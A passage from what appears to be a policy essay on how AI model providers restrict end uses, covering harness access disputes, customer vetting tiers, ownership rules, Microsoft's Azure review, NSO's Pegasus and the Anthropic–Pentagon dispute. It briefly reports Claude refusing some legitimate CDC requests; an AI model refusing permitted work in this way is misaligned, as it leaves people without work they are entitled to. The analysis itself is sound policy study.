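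Steinberger thought the aim was to favour Anthropic's own products. He accused the company of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI in February, so he had an interest in the dispute, though that doesn't make him wrong. *A Claude Code Subscription Is Not a Developer Credential* makes a related argument about Dispatch, a personal agent that Anthropic launched in March. Dispatch keeps its memory of the user's preferences and projects on Anthropic's servers. People who use Claude through their own harness can keep that memory themselves and take it to a competitor.

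Events in May give this charge some support. Anthropic obtained the whole capacity of a SpaceX data centre and doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic proposed to meter outside harnesses separately. Limited capacity may explain why Anthropic had to ration something, but not why it rationed other companies' software first. In April, Cherny had said that Anthropic was prioritising customers who used its own products and API, according to Axios.

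So Anthropic's motive was commercial at least in the sense that it wanted heavy users to pay more. The open API and OpenClaw's later return are evidence against the stronger claim that it wanted to shut rival harnesses out of Claude altogether. VentureBeat suggested that the timing of Google's bans was pointed, because they came about a week after the announcement that Steinberger was moving to OpenAI. That is suggestive, but the overloaded servers Google complained about would also explain the timing.

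None of these reasons was about forbidden end uses. Even Google's word "malicious" referred to how people obtained tokens and how many they consumed.

### Wrongful bans and reversals

In January, Anthropic's abuse filters automatically banned some subscribers, although the company had meant only to stop their tools from connecting. Shihipar acknowledged the error, and within about a day of the first reports he said that Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew of. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said how many subscribers were banned.

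Google's users had a longer wait. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a paying customer complained of permanent bans without warning, followed by automated rejections of appeals. Mohan conceded that some users hadn't known they were breaking the rules and promised them a way to regain access. Google posted an appeal form on 27 February, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. But the bans continued. In *WARNING*, Erik_Benson wrote in March that Google had banned the account for using a proxy tool that its own Gemini 3 Flash had recommended the day before.

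Some users also said Google had closed their entire accounts, including email, while Google maintained that it had cut off only Antigravity. People worried about losing whole accounts again on 28 November, when a developer posted a notice that Google had disabled his account and might delete it the following year. Google restored the account the next day. It called the lock a false positive caused by a long period of inactivity followed by a gifted trial, and said the lock was unrelated to Antigravity.

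By then several well-known developers had said they were afraid to use their Gemini subscriptions. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, reports that Google promises in its new terms that breaking Antigravity's rules will affect only access to that coding tool. Copes adds that users can appeal to regain access.

The threat of losing an email account is a strong deterrent, but mainly for honest customers. According to the complaint on Google's forum, people who abuse the service at scale open thousands of disposable accounts. They lose almost nothing when Google closes one, whereas a subscriber who signed up with a main address and a real credit card could lose years of correspondence over a mistake. A provider that wants to act quickly on uncertain evidence therefore has good reason to keep the penalty small and easy to reverse.

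### The same request with a different bill

Suppose the OpenClaw user who wanted to scan twelve machines had a Claude subscription in early April. On 3 April, the scan would have counted towards the monthly plan. On 5 April, OpenClaw could have sent the same messages to the same model with an API key, and Anthropic would have billed the user for the tokens. Anthropic would have received the same commands and results as before, and would have been no surer who owned the machines.

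The restrictions may have reduced what Anthropic knew about some users. After the January block, OpenCode began selling a $200 monthly plan that reportedly sent requests through a business API gateway. A programmer who switched to it from a Claude subscription stopped being Anthropic's direct customer and became one of many users whose requests came through an intermediary, which might or might not pass on user identifiers.

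An earlier cutoff had the opposite effect. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding program, less than a week's notice that it would cut most of the Claude capacity Windsurf was buying for its users. Windsurf then asked users to supply their own API keys, which made those who did Anthropic's direct customers. Whether a restriction improves a provider's view of end users seems to depend on where those users go next, and neither cutoff was designed with that in mind.

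Anthropic's current rules for hosting Claude Code let another company offer the unmodified program on its own platform, but every end user must sign in with their own Anthropic key, Claude subscription or cloud account, and the host may not pay for their usage or resell it. This avoids the contractual gap in the usual chain, because each user has accepted terms directly with Anthropic or its cloud partner. A user can also lose access without affecting the host's other customers. The arrangement suits programmers much better than, say, an HR department that wants a finished product and one invoice.

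Apart from the dispute over harnesses, Anthropic also had one in January over who was using Claude. Staff at xAI had been using Claude through Cursor, another coding program. Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, told them that Claude had stopped responding there and that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. VentureBeat connects the block with Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing products. If Wu's account is right, Anthropic blocked a particular end user through an intermediary without cutting off the intermediary's other customers. But xAI is a well-known company whose staff Cursor could presumably identify. A surveillance contractor paying with a personal card would be much harder to identify.

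### Substitution and foreign availability

OpenCode added support for ChatGPT subscriptions about a day after Anthropic's January block. OpenClaw already accepted plans from several companies, and its documentation now suggests OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI as alternatives to Claude. On 27 March, a week before the April cutoff, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) explained how to move an agent to an open model, either hosted by another company or running on the user's own hardware. It recommended the hosted option as the quicker of the two.

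Switching models is easy because the harness keeps the history and tools, so the user may need only a new login and a change of settings. A few things don't transfer, such as the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 saves during a session, which no other model can read. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people left Claude. Angry posts about cancelled subscriptions are poor evidence, because some of those people may have come back after a week.

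Export-control officials call a similar problem foreign availability. Under BIS's rules, it exists when buyers in the restricted country can get an item of comparable quality from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. If BIS finds foreign availability, it can remove the control, though the government may keep it for national security reasons.

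A control can also encourage someone to create a substitute for the restricted product. In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites onto its list of controlled weapons. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space then marketed satellites as free of restricted American parts, and Chinese rockets launched some of them. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back under BIS's looser controls.

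The alternatives to Claude clearly met the availability test for ordinary coding. Whether their quality was comparable is more doubtful, since many people argued for months to keep Claude when they could have switched in an afternoon. Whether their quantity was sufficient depends on how the model is run, because a hosted model can serve thousands of new customers while a local one needs a powerful computer for each user or team.

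The comparison is less direct for forbidden uses, because OpenAI welcomed programmers whom Anthropic had priced out, but it also bans weapons design and would not knowingly accept someone whom Anthropic had banned for it. Countries likewise try to agree on common export control lists so that a buyer refused by one can't go to another. Seagate's decision to keep supplying Huawei mattered so much because its main competitors had stopped.

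A downloadable model removes that dependence on a willing seller. Once somebody has a copy and a computer to run it on, no provider receives their requests or can refuse them. The model also doesn't have to be as good as Claude. One that fails half the time may be useless for designing a missile but adequate for sorting a former employee's posts by date, so switching to local models weakens some end-use restrictions much more than others.

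## What customer vetting can and cannot establish

A provider can still ask who is using its model even if it can't control which harness calls it. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded customer vetting in 2026, and their models now help vetted customers with security work that the models refuse to do for everyone else.

A provider can use vetting to answer four questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose the startup that sells security check-ups applies for this kind of access.

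| Question | Usual check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the founder a real person? | Government photo ID and a live selfie | A real person can front for somebody else |
| Who owns the company? | Business registration, tax and ownership records | The owner may be a stand-in, or may sell the company later |
| Is it qualified for sensitive work? | Certificates, accreditation, published work, references | A skilled tester can also break the law |
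| Is the declared use true? | A written description, a promise, later monitoring | The proof is often in someone else's hands, and plans change |

The declared use is the hardest to check because there is no record yet of what the startup will do with Claude. Anthropic can compare its other answers with records that a passport office, a company register and an examining body made before the startup applied.

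A technical test could show whether some scans are authorised. Companies that issue security certificates for websites make applicants prove that they control a site, for instance by placing a particular file on it. A provider could demand the same proof before an agent scanned a hospital's web servers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists such a test among its requirements, and it would not help against most other forbidden uses, such as tracking a former employee.

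### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic may ask customers for identification when they want certain capabilities, or as part of platform integrity and safety checks, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Individuals show a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number, which show that a company exists but not necessarily who owns it.

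For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, all of which include its Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it allows | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised simulated break-ins, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
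| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or business | Proof of authority to test such systems; Anthropic reviews it with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one piece of outside evidence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, describe its services publicly and employ two certified testers. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A criminal group could buy a dormant company to satisfy the one-year rule, but would find it harder to recruit two certified testers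 willing to give their names.

Companies and governments with their own testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This requirement comes closest to checking the declared use, but the confirmation covers the team's general practice, and Anthropic doesn't ask to see the approval for each test.

Anthropic enforces some of the other conditions through its developer console, which keeps the extra access switched off until the customer's settings meet the requirements. Red Team and Specialized Access don't work with API keys there, and Defense Access will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends short-lived credentials instead, which would be much less useful to a thief than a permanent key. A harness that accepts only a pasted-in API key would need changes to work with them. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word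 for other conditions, such as background checks on staff.

Approved customers must also let Anthropic retain their data, unless they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic can therefore usually monitor the customers it vets, though it may be unable to read text from some of those with the most access.

Anthropic has a separate programme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable passes questions about life-science research to Anthropic's Opus models, while programme members can put them to Mythos. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants when it announced the models. According to an earlier account of its safeguards, Anthropic had previously vetted users exempt from its classifiers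 by hand, looking at their legitimacy, policy compliance and information security.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and organisation checks

OpenAI checks organisations that want access to some of its more advanced models. OpenAI says it may ask for business documents, compare them with official registration or tax records, and screen the applicant for risk. In April 2025, Singh reported that one person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. That limit slows down someone who wants many accounts, but they could still verify about four organisations a year, or more with friends' IDs.

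OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of its Daybreak product suite. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. Approved organisations can get Daybreak Red, which reduces refusals on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra and gives access to models built for security work. The most restricted of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval, and OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from network addresses on its allowlist.

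OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals also need a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. The key protects a member's account from theft, but it doesn't stop the member from misusing the model.

The checks can wrongly approve or reject customers. OpenAI says it removed Daybreak Blue from some individuals after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but didn't say whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed.

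OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. The company considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI says its application form also asks institutions to vouch for their channels for reporting misconduct and their controls on insiders. This is sensible because a university can watch a laboratory far more closely than a model provider can.

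In describing these programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI give no figures for applications, refusals or misuse, so outsiders can't tell what share of applicants the reviewers reject.

### Who vets the customer's customers?

Suppose Anthropic approves the startup for Red Team Access. That approval covers work on the startup's own systems. To scan a client's machines, the startup needs a second approval for "external use", and whether it gets one depends on who operates the model.

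If the startup's own testers run Claude and give the client a finished report, Anthropic calls this a managed service and accepts applications. It also accepts some defensive products in which the client can't direct the model or see its raw output, but only with Defense Access and data retention. If clients can type instructions to the agent through the startup's website, Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications. The startup can still sell that product using a model with ordinary safeguards.

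OpenAI bans Daybreak members from reselling their access, building it into products or passing it to outside users. It directs companies with customer-facing products to a separate partner programme. Both companies have therefore largely avoided relying on intermediaries to vet end users of their least restricted cyber models. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* describes OpenAI's limits on access through outside platforms, where the company knows less about the user and their purpose.

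Anthropic has another arrangement for coding tools and similar platforms. The platform gives its customer an enrolment link, the customer applies to Anthropic directly, and Anthropic attaches the approval to that customer's account on the platform. This way, Anthropic learns who the end customer is even though another company runs the product. A reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum for the coding program Cursor, said the arrangement was available to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

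After a provider vets an organisation, the organisation still has to vet its own people. Anthropic lets a vetted organisation's administrators add staff without a new application, though for the two higher tiers they may add only members of the team named in the original application. Anthropic delegates more in its discounted plan for scientists, where it verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add the other researchers.

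Banking has the same problem when a foreign bank holds an account at an American one to make payments for its own clients. International standards require the American bank to examine the foreign bank's controls, but don't normally require it to identify each of the foreign bank's clients. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud computing. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did too. A model provider could likewise require a router to keep identity records and produce them on request. The provider would then have to inspect a sample of them.

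### Where a customer is and who owns it

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia and some other countries, and forbids customers to provide access in breach of those limits. Location alone is a weak test, because a Beijing company can open an office in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies.

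A few weeks later, BIS published a similar rule for export controls. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that BIS had previously applied its Entity List only to the names and addresses on it. Under the new Affiliates Rule, the restrictions also apply to any foreign company if parties on the Entity List or certain other US lists together own 50% or more of it. BIS borrowed the idea from the Treasury's sanctions rules.

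The two tests can produce opposite results for the same customer. Suppose a Beijing instrument maker owns part of a Singapore holding company, which owns 80% of an Irish startup. Unrelated investors in Singapore and Ireland own the rest. The startup wants American chips and a Claude account.

| Beijing company's stake in the holding company | Is it on the Entity List? | BIS's affiliates test, if in force | Anthropic's majority test |
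|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Yes | Not met, but a warning sign the exporter must look into | Not met |
| 50% | Yes | Met | Not met, because half is not a majority |
| 60% | No | Not met | Depends on the method |
| 70% | No | Not met | Met |

In the 50% case, BIS applies its test to each company in turn. The listed company owns half of the holding company, so the holding company counts as restricted. The holding company owns 80% of the startup, so the startup counts as restricted too, even though multiplying the stakes would give only 40%.

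In the 60% case, the Beijing company owns a majority of the holding company, which owns a majority of the startup, but multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company 48% of the startup. Anthropic's phrase "directly or indirectly" could support either way of measuring ownership. Anthropic could also refuse the startup in any of the four cases if it concluded that the Beijing company controlled the startup by other means, such as the right to appoint directors.

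The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule is not currently in force. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 in response to trade negotiations with China. Shortly before the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. Anthropic's rule is not tied to trade talks, but Anthropic can also change it without asking anyone.

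The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has meanwhile adopted a test that is closer to Anthropic's, though its purpose is different. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The customer need not be on any list. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule concerns the supply of chips, so it doesn't require Anthropic to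 check who owns each API customer.

All these tests work only if ownership records name the real owners. If a friend in Singapore holds the Beijing company's shares in his own name, the paperwork shows no Chinese owner. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows of a listed owner but can't work out its stake would have to resolve the question or get a licence. A provider could similarly refuse its higher tiers to companies that won't document their owners. But even perfect records wouldn't expose an independent company that buys on someone else's behalf, as Company-1 allegedly did.

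A supplier may also sell to one associate of a banned organization after discovering another. According to Miller & Chevalier, Cadence's lawyers had connected its customer with the banned Chinese university and worked to end the relationship, but Cadence then exported to another associated entity.

### Does knowing the customer deter misuse?

Vetting might deter people because it links their names to what they do, or because passing it is too burdensome. Banks have the longest record of vetting customers. Most countries require them to identify customers and the owners of corporate customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones.

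In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that form companies for clients identified their customers, as international standards required. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it didn't ask for any. Firms in tax havens complied better than those in rich countries such as the United States.

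Even a bank that knows who its customers are may not monitor their transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty to US money-laundering charges in October 2024, after leaving 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years. One man laundered more than $470 million through the bank and gave its employees gift cards. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

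Bank checks may still deter some criminals. Those who gave up don't appear in the figures, and those who persist may have to pay a professional launderer. But the banking record gives little reason to assume that identification alone prevents much misuse. Identification seems more useful for finding people afterwards, provided that somebody is watching the account and has a reason to look.

Model providers have some advantages over banks. Reviewing 75 named testers is easier than reviewing millions of account holders, and a provider can read many of the testers' requests. A security professional who could lose an accreditation over misuse also has more at stake than someone with a throwaway email address. But a state intelligence service can give its staff real qualifications and a real company, and has no reason to fear losing either.

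Proposals for vetting cloud computing customers have borrowed heavily from banking but offer little evidence about results. Ansari describes Egan and Heim's proposal that the US government require cloud companies to check customers that develop advanced AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes checks on buyers of computing power as part of a system for pausing dangerous AI training. It would add audits and reviews of computing logs, because enforcement without verification "invites covert circumvention". This argument applies equally to model access, where the log is the evidence of whether a customer kept to its declared use.

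### Who is left out

Restricting the strongest capabilities to vetted users makes most sense where few people need them and those people are easy to recognise, as with exploit development and some virology. Without vetting, a provider would have to either refuse hospital security teams or help everyone who claimed to belong to one. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected companies and agencies gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before wider deployment.

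Vetting is much less useful for preventing surveillance, because almost any office worker has an innocent reason to search for and summarise public posts. A provider could not sensibly require customers to have a certificate to do this.

Every check also excludes some honest people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people apply, 20 of whom intend misuse, and reviewers refuse 80% of those 20 and 10% of the others. They would stop 16 misusers and turn away 998 honest applicants, or about 62 for each misuser. That might be well justified for help with a pandemic virus but far too strict for routine malware analysis. Anthropic reduces the harm to honest applicants by letting people reapply after seven days, although a dishonest applicant can also use the week to find better documents.

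The exclusions affect some groups more than others. Independent researchers can't apply for the offensive tiers at either company, however skilled they are. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer reported that they completed OpenAI's check, were told it had succeeded, and then found a rejection with no way to retry. One complaint can't establish an error rate. But OpenAI confirms that its support staff can't overrule a Daybreak verification decision or explain the checks behind it, and that Daybreak isn't available in every region.

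Foreign researchers have had less access to the strongest models. At its launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add foreign ones. Earlier in 2026, the US government had imposed an export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. When it lifted the ban, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Hospitals outside the US may therefore face the same attackers as US hospitals without access to the same tools.

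Identity checks also create a privacy risk. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, collects and holds the ID documents and selfies, and Anthropic can open the records when it needs to. Anthropic says it doesn't use them for training or marketing, but a researcher who studies a government's spyware may still have good reason to stay out of these records.

A vetting programme also gives whoever runs it power over other people's work. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists grounds for refusal that go well beyond identity. Under it, Anthropic considers whether a government could compel the customer to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable attempts to predict how the model will be used, but they involve political judgements. Anthropic can also withdraw access at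 its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The US government also has power over access. Anthropic first let about 50 organisations try Mythos, according to Tangermann in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report recounted in *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), the White House then tried to stop Anthropic from extending access to about 120 corporate users while federal agencies were using the model themselves. A government may have good security reasons for limiting access, but doing so also gives it an advantage over everyone without access, including companies and countries that might need to defend themselves against it. Publishing the criteria for access and allowing outside appeals would reduce that risk without opening the model to everyone.

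### No reported misuse on the restricted models

Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 misuse report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, none involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is encouraging, but vetting can't explain why so few cases involved Fable, which anyone can buy. Fable's classifiers, higher price and short time on sale are more likely explanations.

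Vetting may have helped with Mythos, but the original group of 50 organisations is too small to show it. If one ordinary account in 10,000 were misusing a model, 50 accounts chosen at random would contain no misuser 99.5% of the time. Even if 6% of organisations like the original 50 were inclined to misuse Mythos, a group of that size would include none of them about 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that Anthropic would notice and publish every case, but the report contains only selected cases.

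The report also covers nothing after August. Since October, individuals with a paid Claude plan, a government ID and a convincing description of their security work have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. Goemans and colleagues point out that malicious users may turn to open models instead, so an absence of recorded misuse on Mythos could partly reflect misuse that has moved to other models.

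## Disputes over government use through contractors and cloud services

Microsoft knew that it was selling cloud services to Israel's Ministry of Defense, and Anthropic knew that the Pentagon was using Claude, so identity checks would not have prevented either dispute. Microsoft couldn't see what the ministry was storing. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude, and the Pentagon denied that a supplier should set limits. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, had a contractual right to inspect its customers' logs but still missed or tolerated serious misuse.

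### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* reports that Israel intercepted the calls, kept them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI. Nine days after the original article, Microsoft opened a formal review and confirmed that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use (Microsoft, 2025).

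Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products once that year. In May it said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. The May review concerned harm to people in Gaza, whereas the August allegation was about storing phone calls, so the two don't strictly conflict. But Microsoft's interviews could reveal only what its employees knew and were willing to say.

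For the second review, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultancy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company doesn't read customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. According to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*, these records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

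Records like these can show that a military customer is renting an enormous amount of storage in a particular country, but not whose voices are on the recordings. The journalists had sources who knew, and Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft could confirm part of the allegation once it was told where to look, but had not discovered the problem on its own in about three years of hosting the archive.

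On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, while the evidence was still preliminary, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The *Guardian*'s sources, in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the *Guardian*'s questions.

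Amnesty International notes that Microsoft confirmed it still supplied the ministry with products for security and military purposes, and Smith said the company's cybersecurity work in Israel would be unaffected. Microsoft could stop some services without stopping others because the ministry had them under separate subscriptions. If the unit later moved some of the same work to another subscription, Microsoft would have only the same kind of business records to detect the move.

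### Pegasus and the limits of a right to see the logs

NSO had much stronger contractual rights than most model providers. Its Pegasus spyware can read messages on a phone and switch on the microphone. NSO sells Pegasus only to government agencies, under Israeli export licences, and its contracts limit use to preventing and investigating serious crime and terrorism. In a June 2021 transparency report, NSO said it had 60 customers in 40 countries and assessed each one's human rights record. It also said that customers had to hand over system logs if NSO investigated them, and that it had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016, losing more than $100 million in revenue.

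A right to logs is useful only when somebody has a reason to request them, and that reason often came from outsiders. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages promising secrets about torture in prisons. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which traced the links to NSO. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered an attack on the phones of about 1,400 users. Citizen Lab helped WhatsApp identify more than 100 activists, journalists and other members of civil society among those users.

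The strongest evidence for NSO's oversight comes from a case in the High Court in London. In August 2020 Cherie Blair, an adviser to NSO, warned a lawyer for Princess Haya, the former wife of the ruler of Dubai, that someone might have hacked the lawyer's phone. A Citizen Lab researcher raised the alarm at about the same time. The court found in May 2021 that agents of the ruler had probably used Pegasus on the phones of the princess, her lawyers and others close to her. NSO told the court that it had ended the customer's contract. NSO's safeguards could therefore lead to a warning and a termination, but only after the customer had spied on one side of a court case.

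NSO also tried a technical restriction, saying that Pegasus could not target phones with American numbers. In 2021 someone used Pegasus against several US State Department employees who worked in Uganda or on Ugandan affairs and had foreign numbers. A country code does not reliably show who owns a phone, and an IP address has the same weakness as evidence of where an API customer's users are.

WhatsApp sued NSO, and court documents made public in 2024 revealed that NSO had by then disconnected ten customers for abuse. In December 2024 the judge held NSO liable for hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. The contract claim succeeded because NSO had itself accepted those terms when it set up WhatsApp accounts. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The case did not decide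 whether NSO's customers had kept to their own contracts. The court was protecting WhatsApp and its systems, and the people whose phones the customers had searched were not parties to the case.

### How Claude reached the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, largely through other companies. Contractors built Claude into their products, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*. From March 2025, the Pentagon could also use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partner platforms.

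The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The whole dispute was over two uses it prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target without a person's decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its end-use restrictions. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't block anything. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down.

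Training can partly enforce restrictions even on a closed network, because the model still refuses requests it was trained to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of the agency's requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Such refusals don't require monitoring, but they can also block legitimate users.

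### The question about Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* argues that public statements by President Trump and General Caine gave anyone at Anthropic good reason to ask whether Claude had been used in the operation. An Anthropic executive raised the matter with a contractor, which press reports identified as Palantir.

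Accounts differ on what the executive meant. America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* cites reports that Anthropic thought the operation might have broken its terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Lin found no record of any attempt to stop the use. No one disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon before the government acted that the company had no objection.

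A provider that can't see the prompts ordinarily starts by asking the intermediary how its model is being used. A startup that resold Claude would have had to answer or risk losing its account. But the Pentagon cited Anthropic's question as one of its reasons for treating the company as a security risk.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

The Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating since autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days.

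On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* pointed out in its headline that the two threats were hard to reconcile.

Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the government responded with four measures:

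- Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out.
- Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.
- In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.
- The Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

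The contractor ban was potentially the most damaging. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) called such a ban a death sentence for any company that depends on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips. The Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off from its own suppliers, much as Anthropic can cut off an app maker by withholding its model.

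OpenAI agreed a contract with the Pentagon within hours. It said it had the same red lines as Anthropic and would enforce them partly by running its own safety software and keeping security-cleared staff involved. thezvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, interprets OpenAI's position to be that anything across those lines is already illegal, so a promise of lawful use is enough to rule it out. In a leaked memo quoted in Lin's order, Amodei told his staff that the safety layer was "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had taken his customer that night. Still, outsiders can't test whether OpenAI's software would catch a forbidden use on a military network.

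### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations separately because Congress assigned review of designations under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenges have had opposite results so far.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
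| Court and date | Lin, in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
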